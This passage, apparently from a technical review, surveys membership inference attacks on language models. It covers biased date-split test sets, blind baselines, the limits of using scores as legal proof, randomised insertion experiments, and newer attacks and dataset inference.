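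| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | true positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| ArXiv, all earlier papers against one month | true positives at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| ArXiv, one month against the next | true positives at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
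| LAION-MI (images with captions) | true positives at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | true positives at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues got the 10.6% in the fifth row by looking only at citations. The members were all the arXiv papers in a training collection that ended in February 2023, and the non-members were papers from March. They flagged every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later as a member, which found a tenth of the members with no false positives.

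The sixth row covers a set designed to avoid that problem, with members from February 2023 and non-members from March. Even so, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label used in the final versions of papers for a computer vision conference.

The blind baselines win more clearly on some datasets than on others. Leads of 0.003 and 0.008 in AUC, or 0.2 percentage points in true positives, are better described as ties. On BookMIA, the baseline's AUC fell to 0.803, below the published attack's 0.880, when Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the classifier's training data and its test data. They also had to rebuild some datasets that weren't public, so those comparisons are less exact.

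A blind baseline also has an advantage over the loss threshold, because it usually learns from labelled examples drawn from the same members and non-members it has to tell apart. Its success proves that the texts alone contain enough information to separate the groups, but not that an attack used that information or would fail on a fair test. If an attack scores 0.75 on WikiMIA, the score could come entirely from dates or partly from memorisation, and we can't tell which from the score alone. To find out, we have to test the attack on a random split. On such a split, Meeus and colleagues found that neither the older attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing on Pythia-6.9B.

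### Can statistics repair an unfair test?

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares a date-split test to an observational study in medicine. If healthier people are more likely to choose a treatment, the patients who take it may do better even if it doesn't work. Here the "treatment" is being in the training data, and a text's date affects both whether it was included and how well the model predicts it.

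One way to correct for differences between member and non-member texts is to compare texts that had a similar chance of being members given their content, much as a medical researcher would. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text must have some chance of appearing in either group. On WikiMIA, a word count separates the groups almost perfectly, so hardly any comparable texts remain. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes another correction, which estimates how much the texts themselves reveal about membership and adjusts for it. This method also requires overlap, as well as certainty about which texts are members.

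Editing members to make non-members avoids the problem of dates, but the edit can raise the loss even if the model hasn't memorised the original. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from six classic novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage". A search of the training data confirmed that the edited sentences didn't occur there. OLMo-2 assigned the original a lower loss in over 90% of pairs, with a difference of about 0.4 in average loss per token. But the difference was about the same whether the training data contained one copy of the original or a hundred, so it seems to reflect the novelist's better choice of word rather than memorisation.

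The choice of non-members also had a large effect on results for famous lines. Twelve such lines, including the openings of well-known novels, appeared a median of about 1,200 times in the training data. With the same members and model, the loss threshold's AUC was 0.83 when the non-members were one-word edits and 0.94 when they were newly written prose. With so few lines, the 0.83 could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98, but the direction of the change is consistent with the earlier results.

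### Could a membership score be proof?

A fair test set would measure how well an attack does on average against one model. But a publisher who sues a developer needs evidence that a particular model trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership inference attack can supply this evidence for an ordinary text and a large commercial model.

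Their argument starts from the false-positive rate. To persuade a judge, the publisher has to show that the attack would be unlikely to accuse an innocent developer. For the loss threshold, the relevant rate is

false-positive rate = probability that the loss on the text is below the cut-off, if the developer trains on the same data without that text.

The probability is taken over possible training runs, with the text held fixed. Researchers can estimate it in a laboratory by training many models without the text. An outsider can't do this for a commercial model, because the training data and method are secret and even one more training run would be far too expensive.

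Counting how often the attack flags other texts that the model certainly never trained on can give a misleading false-positive rate for the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose that, in models trained without it, the disputed text has a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the attack flags none of the other texts, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, but the rate for the disputed text is 50%.

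The example is artificial, but the practical substitutes also have problems. Texts written after the cut-off date differ from the disputed text in the ways described above. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but they don't help with a book from 2010. Even for recent texts, a developer whose latest data is from February may have downloaded arXiv the previous summer, in which case the February arXiv papers assumed to be members are non-members too.

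An author might instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished, so a model may assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it. Even if the drafts were equally good, publication leads other people to write about the final version online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him.

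### What would count as proof instead

The remedy, according to Zhang and colleagues, is for the owner to introduce the randomness before publication. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 meaningless codes at random and hides it in an article's web page. Later it computes the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them. If the model never trained on the code, nothing about the model depends on which one the newspaper picked, so the published code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For N possible codes, the chance that it ranks among the k lowest losses is therefore

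false-positive rate ≤ k/N.

If the newspaper accuses the developer only when the code it chose has one of the ten lowest losses, it will wrongly accuse at most 1% of the time. This inference is sound because the newspaper knows exactly how it chose the text. The test uses the same loss measurement as before, and the newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the training data or retrain the model.

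Watermarking works on a similar principle. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly throughout a text, then checks whether those words are also more frequent in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that could detect this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

Neither method helps with text that is already public. For such text, they accept verbatim extraction as evidence, where a short prompt makes the model write out a long, distinctive passage. If there are vastly more plausible continuations than prompts tried, a match by luck is very unlikely. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, so the exact false-positive rate is unknown, but reproducing a few hundred words of a news story is strong evidence that the model was trained on them. The developer may still have copied them from someone else's quotation rather than from the owner's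 page.

Some later work tries to save the statistical approach by changing what the test guarantees. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to control the share of wrong identifications within a whole set of texts rather than judge each text separately. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares the disputed text with matched non-members on the same model, which avoids training other models. Its guarantee requires the disputed text and the comparison texts to be exchangeable, meaning that if the disputed text were also a non-member, its score would be no more likely to stand out than any of theirs. This is a serious reply to the objection that retraining is impossible, but the accuser must then defend the choice of comparison texts, and the test sets above show how easily that choice goes wrong.

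Zhang and colleagues do not object to membership inference where the experimenter controls the data. Researchers can still use it to test privacy defences, to audit differential privacy, or to find promising candidates for extraction, which they then check by other means.

### Assigning texts to training at random

Researchers who control the training can choose at random which texts to include. Members and non-members then differ only by chance, like the groups in a randomised trial. Training a separate large model for every text would be too expensive, so in practice researchers train one model on many randomly chosen texts.

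In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the pretraining data of language models. Hubble is a set of open models with 1 or 8 billion weights, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each "perturbed" model, trained with the insertions, has a "standard" twin trained on the same data without them. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat conversations, one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases, and questions from standard tests of language models.

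The researchers assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They removed training documents that matched the inserted texts so the counts would be accurate. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger collection.

When a model is trained on several inserted texts, one insertion might affect its loss on another, which can't happen if every text has its own model. To check for this, Wei and colleagues trained three small models, each given only one category of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test questions). These models memorised their category about as well as the model given all three.

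The table gives the AUC of four attacks on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are always texts assigned zero copies. The books are little-read works from Project Gutenberg, the biographies are computer-generated from a template, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Min-K%++ refines Min-K%, and the zlib attack divides the loss by the compressed size of the text.

| Inserted text | Attack | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies | All members |
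|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Books | Min-K% | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Books | Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.666 |
| Books | zlib | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Biographies | Loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Biographies | Min-K% | 0.537 | 0.651 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
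| Biographies | Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.714 |
| Biographies | zlib | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.676 |
| MMLU | Loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.673 |
| MMLU | Min-K% | 0.529 | 0.626 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| MMLU | Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.743 |
| MMLU | zlib | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.644 |

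The loss threshold is barely better than guessing on text with one copy, much as on the Pile, but almost perfect on text with 64 copies. So a fair test can show that the attack detects membership when the model has memorised the text well enough. The figures in the column for all members depend heavily on how many members have each number of copies. The AUC of 0.629 for books averages over some passages that the attack almost never misses and others on which it is nearly guessing, so it does not mean that the attack has a modest ability to recognise any given book.

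Min-K%++ has the highest AUC in most columns up to 16 copies but falls behind the plain loss at 64 and 256 copies, which surprised Wei and colleagues. On the same texts, plain Min-K% performs almost the same as the loss.

Memorisation depends on the amount of training data and the timing of the copies, as well as their number. With the same number of copies, the 8B model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. In the 1B models, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training showed no sign of memorisation by the end.

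This may help explain why Nik Khah found so little benefit from naturally occurring copies. On a 1B OLMo-2 model, the loss threshold's AUC fell from 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. OLMo-2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble collection contains. The sentences were also only 10 to 16 words long, and most of the non-members shared all but one word with a text that appears many times in the training data. A model that had memorised the original text would predict most of the edited sentence well too.

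### What one exposure does

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used random assignment to measure the effect of a single exposure more precisely. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert into the training data. With these insertions, they repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, following the developer's recipe and data order. The developer's released model, trained on the same sequence without the insertions, served as an almost ideal reference model.

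The experiment used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never trained on. Training once on one document from each pair lowered that document's loss by an average of 0.022 per token relative to the one left out. The trained-on document improved more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the loss threshold's AUC was only 0.519. By the bell-curve formula, an effect of 0.022 and an AUC of 0.519 imply a spread between documents of about 0.33, or 15 times the effect. Subtracting the ideal reference's loss raised the AUC to 0.767, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.02.

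Even with that reference, which no outsider could have, the attack found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Banaei and colleagues also used the same score to try to identify individual members while keeping false identifications to 5% of the list. They could identify none, even when half the candidates were members.

The experiment also measured an instance of the Harry Potter problem. The loss on arXiv papers that the researchers had left out still improved by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper improved its loss by only a further 0.023. Without matched papers as a control, an accuser who compared the two models' losses on an arXiv paper would mostly be measuring whether the model had trained on similar papers.

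Membership is much easier to detect for a collection than for a single document. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been used, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference the developer had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the publicly released checkpoint from before mid-training. All three figures depend on having a comparable unused document for every document in the collection. Without these matches, the shift affecting all arXiv papers would not average out in a larger collection.

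## Can newer methods find what the loss threshold misses?

A language model's losses contain much more evidence about membership than a single threshold can use. Banaei and colleagues recovered a good deal of it by subtracting an ideal reference model's loss. Outsiders have no such reference, so newer attacks substitute for it by estimating how hard a text is to predict or by using the losses of individual tokens instead of their average.

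Gains in AUC are good evidence for these attacks only on test sets free of the distribution shift described in the previous section.

### Correcting for how hard a text is

The most direct correction is the difficulty calibration described earlier for classifiers, with a second language model as the reference:

score = loss on the target model − loss on the reference model.

A low score suggests membership, but the score also reflects other differences between the two models, such as their size and the rest of their training data, which add noise. If the reference model was trained on the text too, subtracting its loss removes the evidence of membership.

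On the Pile's random split, Duan and colleagues used a reference model that somebody else had trained for other purposes. It raised the AUC on the 12B Pythia model by less than 0.07 for Wikipedia and web pages. A better reference model is hard to get because it should be trained on similar data that excludes the text being tested, and developers seldom disclose their data. Pretraining a model just for the attack is very expensive.

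The zlib attack replaces the reference model with an ordinary compression program:

score = average loss / compressed size of the text.

Repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses to very few bytes, so dividing the loss by the compressed size raises its score relative to other text. Suppose a sample that repeats "I love you" has an average loss of 0.1 and compresses to 20 bytes, while a memorised licence has a loss of 0.3 and compresses to 500 bytes. The loss threshold would rank the repeated phrase first. The zlib score is 0.005 for the phrase and 0.0006 for the licence, so the licence ranks first.

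This correction suited the search through GPT-2's own output, where repeated phrases were the main false positives and every sample had the same number of tokens. It is less suited to texts of different lengths. The loss is an average and the compressed size is a total, so a longer text gets a lower score even if the model predicts it no better. Compression also detects only repetition, so it can't distinguish a familiar subject from an obscure one. On Hubble's randomly assigned texts, zlib did slightly worse overall than the plain loss.

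The neighbourhood attack, which Mattern and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the target model as its own reference. The attacker makes many slightly altered copies of the text, for instance by swapping a few words, and computes

score = loss on the text − average loss on the altered copies.

The neighbours have the same subject and style as the original, so they should be about as hard to predict. If the original has a much lower loss than its neighbours, the model may have memorised its exact wording. However, the author's own words usually fit better than substitutes. As Nik Khah's one-word edits showed, the resulting difference in loss can be far larger than the effect of a single exposure. The attack can also need hundreds of queries per text.

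Duan and colleagues included the zlib and neighbourhood attacks in their tests on the Pile and found that most attacks performed close to random guessing on most sources. Of the three corrections, only the reference model has clearly improved on the loss threshold in a fair test of pretrained models.

### Choosing which tokens to count

The Min-K% attack keeps only the hardest tokens:

score = average loss of the k% of tokens with the highest loss.

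Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. Suppose ten tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 4 and 6. Their average is 1.3, but with k at 20% the score is the average of the two highest losses, which is 5. If every token had a loss of 1.3, the average would be the same but the score would be only 1.3, so Min-K% would rate the text as much more likely to be a member.

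It can also amplify the effect of a short memorised passage. In the earlier 200-token example, memorising a ten-token phone number lowered the average loss by 0.225. With k at 20%, the score averages the losses of the 40 hardest tokens. If the next ten hardest tokens have losses of about 3, they replace the phone number's tokens, which had losses of 5 before memorisation, and the score falls by 10 × 2/40, or 0.5. But the losses of the hardest tokens also vary more from text to text, so a drop twice as large can be no easier to detect.

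The hardest tokens contribute most of a text's total loss, so Min-K% and the plain loss tend to rank texts in the same order. This would explain why Min-K% did no better than the plain loss on Hubble.

Min-K%++ adjusts each token for what the model expected at that position:

token score = (log p − μ) / σ.

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's predicted distribution. The attack averages the lowest k% of these token scores, and a higher average suggests membership.

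Two tokens with the same loss can get very different scores. Suppose the model gives one candidate 90% and another 10%, and the actual token is the less likely one. That token has a loss of 2.30 and a score of −3. At another position, the model gives one candidate 20% and eight others 10% each. If the actual token is one of the eight, its loss is also 2.30, but its score is only −0.5, because nearly any token would have been mildly surprising there. The score corrects for how hard each position is to predict, and the attacker doesn't need a second model to compute it. However, the attacker does need the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces don't return.

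On Hubble, the adjustment gave Min-K%++ a real but small advantage over the plain loss. For texts inserted once, its AUC was at most 0.051 higher.

### The order of the tokens

Both of these scores ignore where in the text each loss occurs. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* that position matters, because a model relies on memory mainly when the preceding words make the next one hard to predict. Their example is a quotation whose first sentence says that the important thing is not to stop questioning. A model that never trained on the quotation is unlikely to predict the next word, "Curiosity". Later in a text, the context often makes the next word easy to predict, whether or not the model trained on that text.

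Their attack, CAMIA, computes several scores from the sequence of token losses:

- The average loss over the first part of the text only, such as the first 200 tokens.
- The slope of a straight line through the losses. A model that recognises a text should become confident sooner, so the losses should fall more steeply.
- The share of tokens with a loss below some cut-off. Unlike an average, this barely changes if one token has an enormous loss. In one text that switched from English to Bulgarian, a single token had a loss of 484.
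- The irregularity of the losses from one token to the next, which tends to be greater for unseen text.
- The average loss divided by the share of tokens that are distinct, a correction for repetition much like zlib's.
- The drop in loss when the model reads the same text a second time. Unseen text benefits more from the repetition, because the first reading tells the model something new.

To combine the scores, the attacker needs a sample of known non-member texts. For each score, the attacker finds the share of these texts that look at least as member-like as the text in question, then adds up the shares. A low total suggests that the text is a member. Another version learns how to weight the scores, which also requires known members.

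In the paper's best-known result, on arXiv papers, CAMIA found 32% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% against the 2.8B Pythia model, compared with 20% for the best earlier attack. The test does not show how much of this gain comes from membership. According to the paper's 2024 version, most tests used the low-overlap non-members that Duan and colleagues had warned against.

The 2024 version also includes a blind baseline that uses word counts. The table compares its AUC with those of two attacks on the 12B Pythia model.

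| Source | Words alone | Loss threshold | Reference model subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| GitHub | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| PubMed Central | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| HackerNews | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Pile-CC | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The loss threshold appears to work very well on the mathematics problems only because the non-members there were harder for any model. Its apparent success vanishes when the attacker corrects for difficulty. CAMIA's gains on the first four sources have therefore not been fairly tested.

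HackerNews and Pile-CC come closer to a clean test, since a classifier based on word counts does little better than guessing on both. CAMIA's AUC was 0.61 on HackerNews and 0.59 on Pile-CC, at most 0.01 above the loss threshold. Its lead was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where it found 7.0% of HackerNews members against 2.1% for the loss threshold, and 10.7% of Pile-CC members against 7.1%. But even these two sources aren't clean. On Pile-CC, the loss threshold does better with the filtered pages than with ordinary held-out ones, and a classifier that ignores word order can't detect that change. CAMIA may well catch some members that the average loss misses, but measuring how many would require a random split.

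### When token losses move together

LiRA compares an example's loss with its losses on reference models trained with and without that example. Applied directly to text, it fits its bell curves to the average token loss, which discards any pattern among the tokens. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) adapted LiRA to keep each token's loss and model how these losses vary together across reference models.

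A hypothetical example with two tokens shows why this can help. Suppose each token's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across reference models, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9 because both tokens belong to the same unusual name. Training on the text lowers the first loss by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

- The average of the two falls by 0.25. Its standard deviation is 0.97, so the signal is about a quarter of a standard deviation.
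- The first loss minus the second falls by 0.5. Its standard deviation is only 0.45, because the variation they share cancels out. The signal is now 1.1 standard deviations.

In effect, the second token serves as a difficulty correction for the first. Rossi and colleagues replace each of LiRA's two bell curves with a multivariate one, which has a mean for every token and a covariance for every pair:

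likelihood ratio = N(token losses; means with the text, covariances) / N(token losses; means without it, covariances),

where N is the height of the multivariate bell curve at the target model's losses.

A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 variances and covariances, too many to determine from a few dozen reference models. Rossi and colleagues therefore blend the measured covariances with a simple pattern in which all tokens vary equally and independently, and they give that pattern more weight when they have few models. They also use one set of covariances for both curves, so that models trained with and without the text contribute to the same estimate.

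They tested this on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people describe themselves. They trained 64 copies of a small recurrent network from scratch and fine-tuned 64 copies of Pythia-1B. They randomly assigned each of 10,000 test texts to exactly half the models, which rules out distribution shift. Each model served in turn as the target, with the other 63 as references.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted attack found up to 87.5 times as many members as ordinary LiRA. This ratio makes the gain sound larger than it is, because ordinary LiRA sometimes found barely more than 0.01% of the members, and 87.5 times that is still under 1%. Adding reference models also helped the adapted attack more, whereas ordinary LiRA stopped improving at about 32 models.

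This is good evidence that averaging loses useful information, at least after repeated training on a small dataset. The fine-tuned models had made seven passes over their data and the recurrent networks ten. Rossi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary LiRA rather than the loss threshold, and they didn't test it on pretraining data, where the signal is much weaker.

### Four thousand models on web text

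Weak results on pretraining data could mean either that the attacks are too simple or that the models reveal very little. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the kind of attack that others had thought would take too much compute. They pretrained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used them as reference models for LiRA.

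The training data came from C4, a large collection of web text. For each experiment, the researchers fixed a pool of texts and trained each model on a different random half of it. Each text was therefore a member for about half the models, and members and non-members differed only by chance. The largest pool had 100 million texts, about a thousand times as many as in earlier studies of this kind.

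They first tested how many reference models the attack needs, using a target model with 140 million weights. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13% in relative terms, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 8%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so they used 128 from then on.

The same study also compared LiRA with RMIA, a newer attack designed to work with few reference models. RMIA divides the target model's result on a text by the reference models' average result, then counts how often this ratio is higher than the same ratio for other texts from the population. With four reference models trained on the text, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. An attacker who can train only a few reference models might therefore prefer RMIA, though reaching very low false-positive rates requires comparing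 the text with many others.

LiRA worked better on the loss (AUC 0.678) than on the logits (AUC 0.576). Converting probabilities to a logit scale was an important part of the attack on image classifiers, because the distribution of their losses is far from bell-shaped. Averages over hundreds of token losses are already much closer to a bell curve, which probably explains why the plain loss works well enough for text.

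The main experiment imitated ordinary pretraining. Each model made one pass over a dataset with 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation under the Chinchilla scaling rule.

| Weights | Training tokens (approx.) | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6 billion | 0.689 |
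| 489 million | 10 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20 billion | 0.553 |

All seven results are better than guessing but below 0.7. A strong attack can therefore detect membership on average, even after a single training pass. But with 128 purpose-built reference models, the attack on the largest model still ranks only 55% of member/non-member pairs correctly.

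Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same AUC at every size, because the data grew in proportion to the model, and they couldn't fully explain the zigzag. Training settings may be part of the reason. In another experiment, the 140M model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass, about 0.1 lower than in the table, which they attribute to a different learning rate and variation between runs. Most differences between rows are no larger than that, so the table is poor evidence that larger models leak less. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the share of members that LiRA found rose steadily with model size.

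Repetition made the attack much stronger. Over ten passes, the AUC on the 140M model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. In another test, a 44M model was trained with either one pass over a full dataset or two passes over half of it, so the total amount of training was the same. The AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. The two-pass model also had half as many different texts to learn, so repetition may not account for the entire increase.

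With 140M-parameter models trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets, so less data did not always mean more leakage. A model trained for a single pass on very few texts may take too few training steps to memorise anything.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting. This is reasonable for an attacker who can sample from the same population but doesn't know the rest of the training set. Banaei and colleagues reached a higher AUC of 0.767 on a model of similar size, but their reference model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the inserted texts. Reference models trained on different random halves of the data differ for many reasons unrelated to the text being tested. Banaei and colleagues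 also inserted their texts late in training, so the model was less likely to forget them.

### How stable are the verdicts?

An attack can have the same AUC on two models but flag different texts. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models, each with 302 million weights, on the same set of about 500,000 texts. They changed only the random seed, which determined the order of the data, and attacked all 127 with the same reference models. The dataset was about a thirtieth of the compute-optimal size, which makes membership easier to detect.

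The AUC hardly moved, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. For each text, they then calculated the flip rate, which is the chance that the attack gives opposite verdicts on two randomly chosen targets:

flip rate ≈ 2q(1 − q),

where q is the share of targets on which the attack calls the text a member. It is 0 if the verdict is always the same and 0.5 if the attack says "member" half the time. With 127 targets, a text whose q lies between about 41% and 59% can't be statistically distinguished from a coin flip.

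At a false-positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members had such coin-flip verdicts. Under a looser definition, a flip rate of at least 0.4, the share was 39.8%. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the members the attack correctly flagged were coin flips by the stricter definition.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that the attack is unreliable for these texts, since another equally plausible training run would have reversed the verdict. But only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts at the 2% rate. If the attack flags a text half the time when it is a member and very rarely when it isn't, a "member" verdict is still fairly good evidence. The instability is mostly in which members the attack misses, so a "non-member" verdict is weak evidence about an individual text.

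One cause is probably the order of the training texts. In the 140M model, members from the end of the single pass were easier to detect than earlier ones, which the model had partly forgotten. A text that comes late in one run may come early in the next. Longer texts and texts with unusual words were also more vulnerable.

A high membership score did not mean that the model could reproduce the text. The researchers took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of the 140M model's training set, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability was 0.0067, or about 1 in 150. For most of the texts, the probability was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or less, and it did not correlate with the membership score.

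The two attacks seem to measure different things. LiRA tests whether the loss is lower than expected for that text, but a loss can be lower than expected and still be far too high for the model to recite the text. Reducing the average loss from 3.0 to 2.9 makes a 50-token continuation about 150 times as likely, but its probability is still around 10⁻⁶³. The experiment can't show how the two are related in larger or more heavily trained models, because this small model could recite almost nothing.

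### Looking inside the model

An attacker who has the model's weights can use more than the loss. Some recent attacks use the gradient, which describes how training on the text would change each weight, in direction and size. If the model has already learned the text thoroughly, the gradient should be small. Other attacks use the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Others use the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it makes a prediction. Hayes and colleagues also review attacks that slightly alter the weights, or fine-tune the model on new data, and then measure how the loss changes.

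All of these methods require a copy of the model that the attacker can run and inspect. Calculating gradients also requires a second computation, running backwards through the network, which takes more memory than calculating a loss. These methods are practical for an auditor inside the company or for anyone testing an open model, but not for a publisher investigating a commercial chatbot.

The winning attack in the 2026 competition that Katzy and colleagues describe used a code model's activations and easily beat the loss threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the weights should add nothing for an attacker who already knows the right cut-off for each example. In practice nobody knows that cut-off, so the model's internals might help by indicating how hard the text is. They might equally help an attack recognise the kind of text in the training set. A fair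 comparison would need randomly chosen members. Song and Mittal's results for classifiers suggest that it should also use the best loss-based attack as its baseline.

### Adding up many texts

A publisher may only need to know whether a model trained on its archive, rather than on one particular article. Weak evidence from thousands of texts can add up to strong evidence about the whole archive.

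The earlier bell-curve calculation, with a membership effect δ and a spread σ between texts, extends to this case. Averaging over n independent texts leaves δ unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, so the AUC for telling a collection of n members from a collection of n non-members is

AUC = Φ(δ√n / (σ√2)).

The table uses δ = 0.02 as before, with σ = 0.5 for the plain loss and σ = 0.05 for a loss that the attacker has corrected very well for difficulty.

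| Texts in each collection | AUC, plain loss | AUC, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | almost 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | almost 1 |

Reducing the spread to a tenth therefore has the same effect as having a hundred times as many texts. Even when the corrections in this section are too weak to identify a single document, they can greatly reduce the number of texts an auditor needs.

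Maini and colleagues developed this idea as dataset inference in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). The owner needs the suspect texts and a comparison set from the same source that the developer certainly didn't use. The method works as follows:

1. The owner computes many membership scores for every text in both sets, such as the loss, zlib and Min-K%.
2. On one part of the data, the owner fits a linear model that weights these scores so as to separate the two sets as well as possible.
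3. The owner applies the weights to the remaining texts, which played no part in choosing them.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspect texts have a more member-like average than the comparison texts.

The second step helps because different scores work best on different kinds of text, and the third prevents the owner from mistaking a lucky choice of weights for evidence. Maini and colleagues tested the method on models trained on the Pile, using the Pile's training and held-out texts. The method distinguished the two with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives.

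In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle at several levels, combining paragraph scores into a score for a document and then for a whole dataset. They describe this as the first successful membership inference attack on pretrained and fine-tuned language models. The attack succeeds on documents and datasets, but the membership of any single paragraph is as uncertain as before.

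The approach depends on the comparison set, because averaging removes random variation but not a systematic difference. Suppose the developer used none of the suspect texts, but they happen to be easier to predict than the comparison texts by 0.02 per token. With 10,000 texts on each side and σ = 0.5, the test would typically return a p-value of about 0.002, wrongly indicating that the developer used the suspect texts, and more data would typically lower it further.

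The comparison texts must therefore differ from the suspect texts by much less than the effect of membership. A random sample the owner set aside before publication would meet this condition. Later articles or rejected drafts usually won't, for the reasons Zhang and colleagues gave. The owner also has to keep the set-aside texts off the internet and out of any other training collection, because any that the model trains on will cancel part of the signal.

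The texts also need to be reasonably independent. A thousand paragraphs from one novel share an author, a cast of characters and a subject, so an unusual style shifts all of their losses together. Treating them as a thousand independent pieces of evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. To judge one book this way, the owner would need other books that resemble it as closely as two random articles from the same newspaper resemble each other, and few authors have any in reserve.
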